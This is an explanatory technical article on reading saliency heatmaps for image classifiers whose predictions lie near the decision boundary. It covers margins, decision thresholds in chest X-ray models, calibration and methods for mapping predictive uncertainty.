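# Interpreting saliency heatmaps for inputs near a classifier's decision boundary

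## Classifiers, decision boundaries and heatmaps

A saliency heatmap colours each part of an input, usually an image, by how much that part matters to a classifier's output. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as dog breeds or lung diseases. Most image classifiers that people draw heatmaps for are neural networks, which learn their numerical settings from labelled examples. Engineers use the maps to find faults in a model, and some hospital software shows doctors a coloured overlay where it has detected an abnormality. A heatmap is harder to interpret when the classifier nearly gave a different answer, because the map then shows the support for a label that a slightly different image might not have received.

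### From pixels to a decision

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel if the image is in colour. The convolutional network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early and fairly simple example of how a classifier processes these numbers. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across a 224 by 224 pixel crop of the image and records how strongly each filter matches at each position. This produces 96 grids of responses, called feature maps. A rectified linear function (ReLU) then sets every negative response to zero, and a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest response in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Later layers process the resulting maps in similar ways. The second layer responds to corners and colour edges, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth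 to whole objects. After the fifth layer, 9,216 numbers remain, and the last layers combine them by weighted sums into one number for each of 1,000 classes.

That final number is the logit of the class: a raw score, which may be negative and has no fixed upper limit. Later networks use other layers in between but generally end in the same way. To turn competing logits into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function. With $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$, the formula is

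$$P_c(x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. It also ties the classes together: the probability of "dog" goes up when the logit of "dog" rises, and it goes up just as surely when the logits of the other classes fall.

### Two kinds of boundary

A softmax classifier gives an image the label with the highest probability. This is also the label with the highest logit, because softmax does not change the ranking of the logits (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, 2021). The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images for which their logits are equal and every other class has a lower logit. An image's rival class is the class it would be assigned if the prediction flipped, usually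 the one with the second-highest logit.

Chest X-ray models mostly work differently, because one patient can have several findings at once. The dataset *CheXpert* (2019), for instance, labels 224,316 radiographs for 14 observations, and the task is to predict a probability for each. Softmax would force these findings to compete. Wollek et al. (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, instead treat each finding as a separate yes-or-no question and pass its logit through the sigmoid function,

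$$\sigma(S)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The resulting probabilities need not sum to one. There is no rival class here: the boundary for a finding is the set of images whose probability equals a chosen threshold. A single radiograph can therefore be borderline for fluid in the lungs and nowhere near the boundary for a collapsed lung.

People often assume that the threshold is 0.5. For rare findings *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), a recent chest X-ray system, treats that value as a poor choice, and its developers search between 0.1 and 0.9 for the threshold that gives each finding the best average of sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients that the model classifies correctly). The software library *TorchXRayVision* (2021) applies an equivalent criterion to its own models and then hides the result from view. If $t$ is the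 best threshold for a disease and $p$ the raw probability, the library reports

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2t} & p\le t\\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{1-p}{2(1-t)} & p>t\end{cases}$$

so that the boundary always appears at 0.5. The raw thresholds can be far lower. *ModaLens* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models that borrowed one of these classifiers to label its images, gives them as 0.053 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 0.327 for lung opacity. On that model a raw probability of 0.06 is a positive call for pneumothorax, while 0.30 is a negative one for lung opacity.

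The rescaling also stretches the two sides of the boundary unequally. For pneumothorax, a raw probability of 0.03 becomes 0.28, which looks clearly negative, and a raw 0.10 becomes 0.52, which looks borderline even though the raw value is nearly twice the threshold. *ModaLens* discarded trials in which either image had a rescaled score within 0.1 of 0.5. By the formula, this band covers raw probabilities from about 0.04 to 0.24 for pneumothorax, nearly all of it on the positive side. Judging whether a prediction is borderline therefore requires knowing whether its score is raw or rescaled.

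### The margin

The margin measures the gap to the decision boundary in logits. For a softmax classifier, it is the logit of the top class minus the logit of the runner-up, $m=S_a-S_b$. For a single sigmoid output, it is the logit minus the logit that corresponds to the threshold, $m=S-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$. In both cases, an input with a margin of zero lies on the boundary. The pneumothorax threshold of 0.053 corresponds to a logit of about −2.9, so a logit of −2.8 is a positive call with a margin of about 0.1.

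With only two softmax classes, the margin $m$ determines the probability. Dividing one softmax formula by the other cancels their shared denominator and leaves $P_a/P_b=e^m$. Since the two probabilities add up to one, $P_a=1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is the sigmoid function again.

| Margin | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | about 0.525 |
| 1 | about 0.73 |
| 2 | about 0.88 |
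| 4 | about 0.98 |

With more than two classes, the ratio of the top two probabilities is still $e^m$, but the top probability alone no longer determines the margin. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a photograph of a dog that a 1,000-class network labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The margin would be about 0.06, making the input borderline, if the runner-up had 33%, but close to 2 if the runner-up had 5% and hundreds of other classes shared the rest.

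Papers define "margin" differently. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) measures its "confidence margin" as the distance between the predicted probability and a boundary such as 0.5. A margin in logits doesn't measure how many pixels would have to change to flip the prediction, because that also depends on how steeply the logits respond to changes in the image.

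### The main families of heatmap

Every method below takes an image and a chosen class and returns one number per pixel or region, which the software turns into colour. In the formulas, $x_i$ is one of the numbers that make up the image and $S_c$ is the class's logit. Some authors use the class's probability instead of its logit, and this choice matters near a decision boundary.

The input gradient is the oldest of the gradient-based maps described here. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit:

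$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For colour images, a gradient saliency map shows the largest of the three absolute gradient values at each pixel. A tiny change to a bright pixel would move the logit a lot. The absolute value removes the sign, so brightness does not show whether making the pixel lighter would raise or lower the logit. The map can also miss a pixel that the logit depends on. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

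Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel itself:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The product therefore estimates contribution, whereas the gradient alone measures sensitivity. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the example of two investments that produce a final capital of $1.05x_1+10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the capital in the second investment. The contributions are 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the capital came from the first. In an image, the meaning of zero depends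 on how the software prepares the pixels. *TorchXRayVision*, for example, takes pixel values from −1024 to 1024, so zero is a middle grey.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, replaces the single derivative with an average. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the absence of any evidence and is often plain black. The software blends the baseline step by step into the real image, computes the gradient at each step and averages:

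$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient, one half, times the distance of 2 gives the variable its full credit of 1. The contributions always add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline, a property known as completeness. The map therefore shows how much each pixel contributes to that difference, which depends on the baseline chosen.

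Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which still record where in the image something is but respond to larger structures such as parts of objects. Each feature map gets a weight, the average derivative of the logit over the map's $Z$ positions, and the heatmap is the weighted sum with its negative values set to zero:

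$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The Grad-CAM map shows roughly where the network found features that raise the logit of the class. For the networks in the original paper, the map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and its soft outlines come from enlarging that grid to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those areas probably belong to other categories in the image, which near a decision boundary include the rival class.

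Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In terms of the logit, the value of a patch $P$ is

$$R_P=S_c(x)-S_c(x_{\text{without }P})$$

and it answers a plain question: how much does the score fall if someone covers this part? They also recorded which label came out on top. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square and became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face. The second record shows directly where covering something carries the image across the boundary. The method is slow, since each position needs a fresh run of the network, and Ancona and colleagues show that the size of the square changes the picture.

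Local surrogate models put a simple, readable model in the place of the network for one image at a time. The best-known is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels (super-pixels), greys out random selections of them, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

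Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the altered copy $z$, $z'$ lists which patches are present in it, $\pi_x$ makes copies close to the original count more, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations with many patches. A patch's weight estimates how much its presence adds to the class's probability near this image. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately, and warn that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

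Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and single-pixel occlusion give identical values on a linear model with a zero baseline. On real networks their values differ, so two heatmaps of one prediction can disagree without either containing an error. When Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, following the occlusion ranking lowered the score more for the first few pixels, and following the Integrated Gradients ranking lowered it more once about 20 were gone.

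### A definite picture of an uncertain answer

When $S_c$ is a logit, none of these formulas contains the competing class's logit or the threshold. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a "dog" logit 4 higher than its "cat" logit, and an engineer adds 3.9 to the "cat" logit for every image. The probability of "dog" drops from 0.98 to about 0.525, but the heatmap for the "dog" logit stays exactly the same.

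The usual display doesn't correct this, because software commonly stretches each map to the full range of colours. *Saliency Maps* scales its Grad-CAM maps this way. A dog that the network labels "greyhound" with 35% confidence gets as bright a patch as an octopus that it wrongly labels an eel with 70% confidence. In the dog picture, the patch lies on a book in front of the animal.

Doctors face a version of this problem. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, examined a commercial system in the emergency department of a Turkish hospital that scores each of eight chest findings from 1 to 100. A score above 50 counts as positive, and an overlay marks the finding's location. At 50 or below, no overlay appears, and even the investigators could not see the score. Another product draws contours once the score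 passes 15%, according to *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules*. Some overlays do show the level of confidence. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* describes an earlier version of that product, which coloured its heat map red for high confidence and blue for low. A reader used to that convention would misread most research heatmaps, in which red means something else.

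A reader with a borderline prediction therefore does best to first check how small the margin is and what in the image or the model makes it small, before interpreting the bright region. The reader can then choose which score to explain and establish what brightness measures on the map. If the map stays stable under small changes, it is worth altering the bright region to see whether the prediction changes. Until these checks are done, there is little basis for attributing the prediction to a particular object or line of reasoning. Few experiments have used images selected by margin, so the evidence for several of these steps comes from ordinary inputs and may not hold for borderline ones.

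## Measuring how close a prediction is to the boundary and finding out why

The margin measures how close a prediction is to the boundary in logits. The image's distance from the boundary is the size of the smallest change to its pixels that would flip the label. An image can have a smaller margin than another image and still be farther from the boundary by this distance.

### Distance in input space

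With a linear classifier, the boundary between two classes is flat, and the shortest route to it runs along the gradient of the margin. A neural network's boundary is curved, but the same calculation gives a first estimate. Changing the pixels by a small amount $r$ changes the margin $m$ by about $\nabla m\cdot r$, where $\nabla m$ lists the margin's derivatives with respect to the pixel values. The smallest change that brings the margin to zero is therefore

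$$r=-\frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|^2}\,\nabla m,\qquad \|r\|=\frac{|m|}{\|\nabla m\|}$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this step in *DeepFool* (2015), an algorithm that looks for small changes that fool a classifier.

An image with a margin of 0.1 and a gradient of length 2 lies about 0.1/2, or 0.05, from the boundary. Another image has a margin of 4, so a two-class model gives its label a probability of 0.98, but its gradient has length 200. It lies about 4/200, or 0.02, from the boundary, so its prediction is easier to flip by altering pixels, even though the model is more confident in it.

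The distance to the boundary depends on the scale of the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.05 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.00013, roughly a thirtieth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. The same change has a length of about 102 on the scale from −1024 to 1024 that *TorchXRayVision* uses.

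The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant up to the boundary. For example, if the margin is $m(x)=x^2-1$ for a single number $x$, then at $x=2$ the margin is 3 and the gradient is 4, which gives an estimate of 0.75, although the boundary at $x=1$ is 1 away. DeepFool deals with this by moving to the estimated boundary point and repeating the calculation there. The next two steps are 0.225 and about 0.025, which bring the total to 0.9997. The algorithm then goes slightly past the boundary to make sure that the label changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a version that goes 2% past. Since the algorithm ends at an image with a different label, the length it reports can be greater than the shortest distance but not less.

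With more than two classes, DeepFool calculates the distance to the boundary with every other class at each step and moves toward the nearest one. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. If that class is 0.5 logits behind the predicted class and the gradient of the difference between the two logits has length 5, its boundary is 0.1 away. If the third-place class is 1 logit behind but the corresponding gradient has length 50, its boundary is only 0.02 away.

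The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found almost all test images very close to the decision boundary in common image classifiers of the mid-2010s. On these models, distance in input space is a poor way to identify doubtful predictions, because even images with large score margins are close to the boundary. A short distance is more useful as a warning that a faint disturbance in the right direction could change the label.

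### Calibration and the threshold

A two-class model with a margin of 0.1 gives its predicted label a probability of 0.525. If the model is calibrated, 52.5% of such predictions are correct, and the proportion of correct labels matches the probability at every other value too. An uncalibrated model may be right more or less often. Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Deliberative Explanations* (2019), call a network's confidence unreliable because networks misclassify many deliberately altered images with high confidence.

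One common correction divides all the logits by a constant $T$, which engineers choose on held-out images so that the probabilities match the observed accuracy. With $T=2$, a margin of 4 becomes 2, and the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88. No label changes, and the distance to the boundary in input space stays the same because the margin and its gradient shrink by the same factor. But a rule such as "a margin below 1 is borderline" picks out different images before and after calibration.

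Calibration on familiar images may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on retinal scans with four labels, then tested them on scans showing other conditions. They ranked the scans by entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability evenly over the classes. A scan of an unknown condition had higher entropy than a familiar scan only about 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. So a large margin on an unfamiliar image is poor evidence that the prediction is safe.

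For a sigmoid output, the margin also depends on the threshold. A raw probability of 0.5 has a margin of 0 if the threshold is 0.5, and of 2.2 if the threshold is 0.1.

The threshold should reflect how bad each kind of error is. If a missed case is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, a positive call is worthwhile when $kp>1-p$, or $p>1/(k+1)$. For $k=9$, the threshold is 0.1. This calculation requires calibrated probabilities, since otherwise $p$ is not the chance of disease.

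*TorchXRayVision* and *PulmoSight-XAI* instead pick the threshold with the best average of sensitivity and specificity. For calibrated probabilities, this threshold equals the proportion of patients who have the finding, which would help explain a raw threshold as low as 0.053 for pneumothorax. A borderline score under this rule means that the image has left the patient's probability of having the finding at about the average for all patients, not that the probability is 50%.

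### Why a margin is small

An image with good evidence for two classes can have the same margin as an image with little evidence for any class. The first might show a dog and a cat together, or a bird with markings that two species share. The second might be blurred or show something absent from the training data. Suppose the top two logits of a 1,000-class network are 9 and 8.9, and all the others are 0. The margin is 0.1, and the two leading classes have probabilities of 49% and 45%. If the top two logits are 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the margin is still 0.1, but the leading class has a probability of 0.13%, barely above the 0.1% of a random guess.

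An input can lie near the boundary because strong evidence for the two classes conflicts or because there is little evidence for either. In a two-class model, softmax gives 0.525 in both cases if the margin, the difference between the logits, is 0.1. The absolute size of the logits is only weak evidence of which case applies, because adding the same number to both leaves the output unchanged. A heatmap that shows negative values can help distinguish the cases. If its contributions add up to the margin, conflicting evidence might appear as +5 in one region and −4.9 in another, and missing evidence as +0.1 in a single region. A map that drops negative values, as Grad-CAM does, may show one bright patch in either case.

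The cause can also lie in the training run. Engineers sometimes build an ensemble by training several copies of a network from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. The average can land near the boundary because half the copies assign high probability to one label and half to the other. Someone with only one copy might see a large margin and no sign of the disagreement. The heatmaps may also be unstable, differing from one copy to another.

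### Entropy and disagreement between models

Entropy and ensemble variance are both common measures of uncertainty, but they respond to different causes. The entropy of a prediction is

$$H=-\sum_c P_c\ln P_c$$

With two classes, entropy in nats ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 0.693, when each has half. Ensemble variance is the average squared difference between each member's output and the ensemble's mean. The table compares two ensembles with the same mean probability.

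| | All members at 0.5 | Half at 0.01, half at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Difference between the two entropies | 0 | 0.637 |
| Variance of the members | 0 | 0.24 |

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) uses the two entropies to split the total uncertainty into two parts. The average entropy of the members measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from natural variation in the data. The remainder measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from inadequate training data or unsuitable modelling choices. More training examples may reduce epistemic uncertainty, while a sharper or additional picture is more likely to help with aleatoric uncertainty.

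The split between epistemic uncertainty and data uncertainty depends on how varied the ensemble members are. If all of them lack the same kind of training example, they may all output 0.5, and the calculation will attribute all the uncertainty to the data. A single ordinary network gives no estimate of the epistemic part.

Several methods produce heatmaps that explain a prediction's uncertainty instead of its class. They explain different measures of uncertainty, so one method's map can be bright where another's is blank.

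### Regions that fit two classes

Wang and Vasconcelos developed deliberative explanations for images with conflicting evidence. The result is a list of "insecurities", each consisting of a region and two classes to which the region might belong. The method works as follows:

1. The software computes a heatmap for the probability of each class, plus one for a difficulty score, which is high when the classifier is likely to be wrong.
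2. At every location it finds the three classes with the highest values, choosing from the network's top five predictions, and records which pairs occur together.
3. For each pair $(a,b)$ it multiplies the two class maps and the difficulty map, $I_{ij}=M^a_{ij}\,M^b_{ij}\,M^s_{ij}$. The product is large only where a location contributes to both classes and to the difficulty.
4. A cut-off turns the product into a region.

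A network labelled one photograph "pelagic cormorant", but one of the regions was ambiguous between the common raven and the white-necked raven, which both have black legs and a black fan-shaped tail. The regions therefore don't always involve the two classes at the nearest decision boundary.

Wang and Vasconcelos tested the method on the 100 images with the highest difficulty scores from each of two datasets, one with 200 bird species and one with more than 1,000 kinds of scene. Few evaluations use only hard images, as this one does, although they didn't select the images by margin. For the birds, a region counted as correct if it contained a body part that looks alike in both species. Random regions had a precision of about 20%, and the method's precision was substantially higher.

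For the scenes, the target was an object common to both kinds of scene, and the measure was the overlap of region and object divided by the total area they cover. Averaged over several region sizes, the product of the class maps alone scored 23.3%. Adding a difficulty map raised this only slightly, to 23.8%, when the difficulty score came from a second network trained alongside the classifier to recognise hard images. Difficulty scores based on the classifier's own probabilities lowered the result, to 21.8% with one minus the top probability and 20.7% with entropy.

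They also showed the regions to online workers, who had to pick the two ambiguous classes out of five. The workers' choice matched the method's for 51.9% of its regions, compared with 26.3% for random crops of the same size. Like the dataset tests, this measures whether people also find the regions ambiguous, not whether changing a region would resolve the model's uncertainty.

In a later version, *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (2023), Wang and Vasconcelos consider every pair among the top five classes and rank the regions by average brightness. When the test images were shifted by 1 to 10 pixels, the overlap between regions was almost always above 75%. The software rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1 before multiplying, so a class with a probability of 2% can affect the product as much as one with 45%.

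The method is also less suited to a pure two-way tie when the heatmaps explain class probabilities. In a two-class softmax model the probabilities add up to one, so the gradient of one class's probability is the exact negative of the other's, and no location can contribute positively to both. The same is nearly true in a model with more classes when two of them hold almost all the probability. Heatmaps of the logits avoid the problem because both logits can rise together.

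### Finding a similar image without the uncertainty

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán et al., 2020) introduces Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that looks for an image similar to the input that the model classifies with little uncertainty, then marks the differences between the two. CLUE is for Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of plausible values for each weight and therefore produce a spread of predictions. It also needs a deep generative model, a second network that has learned to turn short lists of numbers, called codes, into realistic images.

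CLUE starts with a code for the original image $x$ and adjusts it by gradient descent. With $g(z)$ for the image that the generative model produces from code $z$, the search minimises

$$\mathcal L(z)=H\big(g(z)\big)+d\big(g(z),x\big)$$

Here $H$ is the classifier's uncertainty about the new image and $d$ is a weighted measure of how much that image differs from the original. The heatmap is the difference between the two images. Because the search is over the codes, the result should still look like a plausible image, whereas a direct search over pixels could produce faint disturbances like DeepFool's. $H$ can be any differentiable measure of uncertainty, so users can use the method to explain total entropy or one of its parts.

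There is usually more than one way to change an uncertain image so that the classifier becomes certain. A handwritten digit between a 4 and a 9 can become a clear 4 if the top opens up, or a clear 9 if it closes. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) presents δ-CLUE, a variant that collects a set of solutions within a fixed distance of the original code. Another variant, GLAM-CLUE, replaces the search for each image with a quick learned mapping. Near a decision boundary, a single solution shows only one way to resolve the uncertainty, so it is worth looking for one on each side.

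### Dividing the entropy among the pixels

Integrated Gradients works for any differentiable output. Perez and colleagues replace the class score with the prediction's entropy, so pixels with positive attributions raise the uncertainty and those with negative attributions lower it. In an example from a dog-or-cat classifier, the map marked a leash and a human hand as sources of uncertainty.

The plain gradient would be a poor substitute for the integral here. In a single two-class network, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the margin is $-m\,P_a(1-P_a)$, so

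$$\nabla H=-m\,P_a(1-P_a)\,\nabla m$$

On the boundary, the margin $m$ is zero and the entropy is at its maximum, so the entropy's gradient map is blank. Close to the boundary, the map is a faint copy of the margin's gradient with the sign reversed, and rescaling the colours to fill the full range hides how faint it is. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because it averages gradients along a path that includes images away from the boundary.

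The path brings problems of its own. With a black baseline, dark pixels receive almost no credit, and the blends between black and the photograph look unlike anything in the training data. Perez and colleagues therefore construct a different path with the help of a variational autoencoder, a network that learns both to compress images into codes and to turn codes back into images:

1. They search for a code whose image resembles the original and receives the same label with almost no uncertainty. This image is the baseline.
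2. They find a second code that reproduces the original image as closely as possible.
3. They move in a straight line from one code to the other, turning each intermediate code into an image. A short direct blend at the end makes up for errors in the reproduction.
4. They add up the effect on the entropy of each pixel's changes along the path.

With $\gamma(\alpha)$ for the image at position $\alpha$ on the path, the contribution of pixel $i$ is

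$$R_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial H(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial\gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline's entropy is close to zero, so the contributions add up to nearly all of the original's entropy. The main tests cover total entropy, but with a Bayesian model the same procedure can map the aleatoric and epistemic parts separately.

To test the maps, Perez and colleagues blurred the pixels with the largest positive contributions and measured how much the entropy fell. They set the blur so that a fully blurred image had maximal uncertainty, so a drop in entropy was not just a side effect of blurring. The table gives the share of entropy removed after blurring had removed 5% of the image's information content.

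| Method | Handwritten digits | Smiles | Bags under the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the autoencoder | 87% | 32% | 17% |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline from the autoencoder | 87% | 18% | 15% |
| Integrated Gradients, plain baseline | 51% | 8% | 12% |
| CLUE | 29% | 3% | 1% |
| LIME | 2% | 1% | 1% |

On digits, the entire gain comes from the new baseline, but on smiles the curved path also helps. Even the best method removed only about a third of the entropy on smiles and less than a fifth on eye bags, so these maps may not find everything that makes a face hard to classify. The scores are also generous because each records the best reduction reached up to that point, and stronger blurring lowered them for every method. CLUE's low scores come from using its image differences to rank pixels, although it was designed to produce a comparison image. None of the tests evaluated borderline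 images separately.

The baseline always belongs to the predicted class, so the map of a digit labelled 4 shows what keeps it from being a clear 4. If a tiny change to the image flips the label to 9, the baseline becomes a clear 9, and the map can change abruptly even though the entropy barely changes. Computing one map for each of the two most likely classes would reveal this.

### Mapping disagreement within an ensemble

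Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, explain the variance of an ensemble. For $M$ networks with outputs $y_1,\dots,y_M$ and mean $\bar y$, the variance is

$$s^2=\frac1M\sum_{n=1}^{M}(y_n-\bar y)^2$$

Their procedure starts with an ordinary heatmap for each network. They mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. They then calculate how the values of each pair of pixels vary together across the networks:

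$$C_{ij}=\mathrm{Cov}_n\big(R_i^{(n)},R_j^{(n)}\big)$$

The diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ is the variance of pixel $i$'s contribution, and each off-diagonal entry describes a pair of pixels. If each heatmap adds up to its network's output, all the entries add up to $s^2$. The full table is too large to view, so Bley and colleagues usually display only the diagonal.

The diagonal map leaves out the covariances between pixels. Suppose one network's contributions from two pixels are +3 and −1, and another's are +1 and +1. Both outputs are 2, so the output variance is zero. Yet each pixel's contribution has a variance of 1, so the map is bright at both pixels. The covariance between them is −1 and enters the sum twice, cancelling the two variances. A bright diagonal map can therefore mean that the networks rely on different evidence for the same answer, which is a reason to read it alongside $s^2$.

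The main benchmark used tables of numbers, with tasks such as predicting house prices. Bley and colleagues built ensembles of ten networks on seven datasets and selected the 100 test cases in each dataset with the highest variance across the ensemble's predictions. They then replaced features in the order each explanation ranked them and measured the area under the curve of remaining variance, where lower is better. The diagonal LRP version averaged 0.269, against 0.288 for ordinary LRP applied to the variance, 0.333 for Integrated Gradients and 0.482 for plain gradients. The lead over ordinary LRP was modest, but it was wider, at 0.354 against 0.398, when the ten predictions came from one network with random units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout.

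The evidence on images comes from a single case study. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify celebrity portraits as male or female, leaving out every picture with a hat, and repeated the experiment with glasses. On test portraits with the missing item, the maps attributed much of the variance in the networks' predictions to the hat or glasses, correctly identifying the gap in the training data. After further training on the omitted pictures, that share fell, and accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.3% for hats and from 97.9% to 98.2% for glasses. However, the 100 portraits in each analysis were those whose variance had dropped most after the extra training, so the study shows the method under favourable conditions. The method also has no uncertainty to explain when every network in an ensemble outputs 0.5, because the variance is then zero.

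### Mapping what the model cannot reconstruct

Wang and colleagues measure how unfamiliar an input is. Their method, egRUE, attaches a decoder to the classifier and trains it to rebuild the input from the features that the classifier has extracted. Where the rebuilt image $\hat x$ differs from the original, the features have probably missed something. The method weights each pixel's error by the pixel's importance for the prediction:

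$$\sigma(x)=\sum_i \omega_i\,|x_i-\hat x_i|$$

The weights $\omega_i$ come from expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines from the training data, and they add up to one. The individual terms of the sum form the heatmap. In two misclassified images, the heatmap highlighted the swollen area in a retinal scan with diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina, and the unusual shape of the nucleus in a blood cell.

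The score was good at flagging errors. On retinal scans, it gave a wrong prediction a higher value than a correct one 78.6% of the time, compared with 75.7% for an ensemble. Wang and colleagues had added scans from another source to the test set, which favors a score that measures unfamiliarity. On tabular patient records for colorectal cancer, plain entropy tracked the size of the model's errors better than the score did, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.60.

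The evidence for the heatmaps is weaker. Wang and colleagues tested them on blood cell images by removing pixels in the order given by each map and measuring the effect on accuracy. Their version reached 0.148, barely ahead of the 0.144 they got when they took the weights from Integrated Gradients. The formula also leaves out the margin and the rival class, so an image exactly on the boundary can have a low score if the decoder rebuilds it well, and a strange image can have a high score despite a large margin.

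## Choosing the score that the heatmap explains

Heatmap software usually explains the logit of one class. A softmax classifier's decision depends on how that logit compares with the others, so near the decision boundary, the brightest region of the map can have no effect on which class is predicted. The user can instead explain the difference between two logits, the probability of a class, or a mixture of scores. Each choice can give a different map of the same prediction.

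### Evidence that two classes share

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two dog breeds, and three parts of the photograph contribute to each breed's logit by simple addition.

| Part of the image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Ear | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Muzzle | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Logit | 5.3 | 5.2 | +0.1 |

Class 1's logit is higher than its rival's by 0.1, which gives class 1 a probability of 0.525 if there are only two classes. Both class maps are brightest on the body, which supplies about 75% of class 1's logit. The contrast map, which shows the last column, is blank on the body, positive on the ear and negative on the muzzle.

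Removing each part in turn shows which map describes the decision. Without the body, the logits are 1.3 and 1.2, so class 1 still leads by 0.1. Without the ear, they are 4.3 and 5.0, so the label flips. Without the muzzle, the margin grows to 0.8 and the probability of class 1 rises to 0.69. The class map shows the ear at a quarter of the body's brightness, although removing the ear is the only change that flips the label.

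Real networks produce similar cases. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) shows a picture of a zebra and an elephant for which layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same map, highlighting both animals, whether the user asks about "zebra" or "African elephant". A contrastive version of the method highlights only the zebra for "zebra".

Existing methods can produce a contrast map if the score they explain is the difference between the logits, $S_a-S_b$. The signed gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are all linear in the score, so the map of $S_a-S_b$ equals the map of $S_a$ minus the map of $S_b$. The same is true of Grad-CAM before it sets negative values to zero.

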